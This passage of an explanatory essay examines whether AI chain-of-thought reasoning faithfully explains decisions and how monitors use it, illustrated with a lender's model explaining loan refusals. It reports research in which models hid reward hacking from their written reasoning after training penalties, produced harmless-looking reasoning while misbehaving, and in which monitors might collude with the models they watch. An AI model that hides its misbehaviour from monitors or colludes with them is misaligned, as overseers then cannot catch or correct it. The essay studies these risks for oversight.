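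The table compares this evidence with the four conditions.

| Condition | Evidence from Zaman and Srivastava | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Unlearning a single step sometimes changes the answer | One step is enough to pass, so the others may not matter |
| Causal dependence | Replacing the text with dots sometimes changes the answer, and silent texts pass on some of a hint's influence | The hint often affects the answer directly as well |
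| Completeness | Some models mention the professor if they get enough attempts | Each text that omits a decisive hint is still incomplete |
| Soundness | None | The argument may be bad even if the model depends on it |

Barez and colleagues treat a text that omits a critical cause as incomplete and therefore unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava define faithfulness as alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning, so a partial text can still be faithful. They are right that hint experiments can't show that everything in a text is false. But a hint that changes the answer is important, and an applicant who wants to contest a decision needs to know about it. In their 2026 version, Barez and colleagues acknowledge that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount of it is still dangerous.

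People often give incomplete reasons too, as Lipton suggested when he compared models with human decision-makers. Barez and colleagues still think models should meet a higher standard. Investigators can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, but people often accept a chain of thought without such a check. Developers can also train a model, deliberately or not, in ways that make its written reasoning differ from its computation. Researchers are also allowed to inspect a model's activations more freely than anyone may inspect a person's thoughts.

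### Explaining, predicting and monitoring

Written reasoning can help predict a model's answer without explaining it, because prediction requires a reliable connection between the two but not a causal one. Suppose the lender's model tends to write "unfortunately" before it refuses someone. An auditor could predict many refusals from this word alone, though it wouldn't explain why the model refused those applicants.

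Monitoring requires even less. An auditor who wants to know whether branch managers influence the model's decisions could search thousands of its texts for mentions of the managers' notes. One clear mention would be a reason to investigate, even if the rest of that text were incomplete. Finding none would prove little, because the notes might affect its decisions without appearing in the texts.

Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how useful written reasoning is for such checks. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposes three types of test for it. In these tests, as *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes them, a separate monitor reads the reasoning but not the final answer, and tries to work out something about the model's behaviour. The monitor might have to detect the influence of a hint, identify which theorems the model used, or predict whether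 the model will claim to have finished a task when it lacked necessary information. A model can do well on these tests even if its reasoning doesn't meet all four conditions for a faithful account.

This kind of monitoring works in practice. *CoT Monitoring*, an early 2025 paper from OpenAI, reports that GPT-4o could read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, and catch it exploiting flaws in coding tasks. OpenAI says in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs.

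Some researchers think written reasoning is most trustworthy when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing, since the model then has to use the text. Barez and colleagues accept this for some tasks, but warn that a model may use its written reasoning to reach the answer to one question and not the next. They recommend checking faithfulness task by task.

Even a faithful text may not help a monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions that must all hold. One is that the monitor catches the harm, but it may be too weak to do so or may collude with the model it is supposed to watch. An accurate explanation therefore doesn't guarantee successful monitoring, and monitoring can succeed without one, because a single sentence can reveal a harmful plan without explaining it.

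### When training changes what a model writes

Written reasoning that is useful for monitoring today may become less useful after more training. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the example of a small training run, separate from its production models, that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly.

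According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored the run by counting mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was growing. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, so the penalty probably caused the drop. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the result to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

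The penalty made the reasoning less complete without making the model behave better. At the end of the run, the reasoning still mentioned almost two thirds of the hacks, so a monitor would have caught many of them. Training against bad reasoning doesn't always have this effect, and according to *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, earlier experiments gave inconsistent results. *CoT Monitoring* found that adding a monitor to the training process could improve a model's behaviour if the training was light. But Barez and colleagues report that models in this research also learned to produce harmless-looking reasoning while still misbehaving.

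*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists other possible causes of a decline in monitorability, including models that reason in their activations instead of in words. If future models can do more reasoning this way, fewer tasks will be hard enough to require written reasoning.

In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports from its own tests that the model's reasoning contains less "incriminating information" about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post that quotes the system card, predicts that monitoring written reasoning will get harder over time.

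### What readable reasoning implies

A readable chain of thought by itself shows only that the model produced an argument people can follow, but this can be valuable. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, then justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification is unfaithful, but a doctor can compare it with the patient's symptoms. Likewise, Applicant A can check whether the policy is to refuse people with a low income and a previous default. In both cases the text helps people judge the answer, but they can't tell from it what the model will rely on next time.

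A model's written reasoning may not reach the people it concerns. *Beyond Training* (2026) found in May 2026 that OpenAI gave users summaries of its models' reasoning rather than the original text. Anthropic offered both full and summarised versions, but some of its models omitted the reasoning by default. A summary can leave out a hint that the original mentioned, so checking the original doesn't guarantee that the summary is faithful.

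If a check establishes that a text is faithful, the text explains one decision. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, it shows that at least one faithful explanation of the model is available. It doesn't make the model transparent in Lipton's sense, because nobody could use it to work through the model's calculations, and it reveals none of the weights. It also doesn't establish what the model would decide for another applicant.

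Passing a hint test shows only that the written reasoning mentioned one hint. The model may have left out another influence that nobody tested for. Experiments that change the text or the model's activations can show that a step affected the answer. English descriptions of activations may suggest causes that the text omits, though these descriptions can also be wrong. No combination of these methods can yet establish that a large model's text includes every critical cause.

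The lender's letters to applicants would have to meet the EU standard of explaining the procedure and principles "actually applied." Suppose the lender tests a sample of its model's explanations and finds that 95% give the real reasons for the decision. If it then sends 10,000 refusals explained by the same model, about 500 applicants will get a wrong or incomplete explanation, and neither they nor the lender will know which letters are affected.
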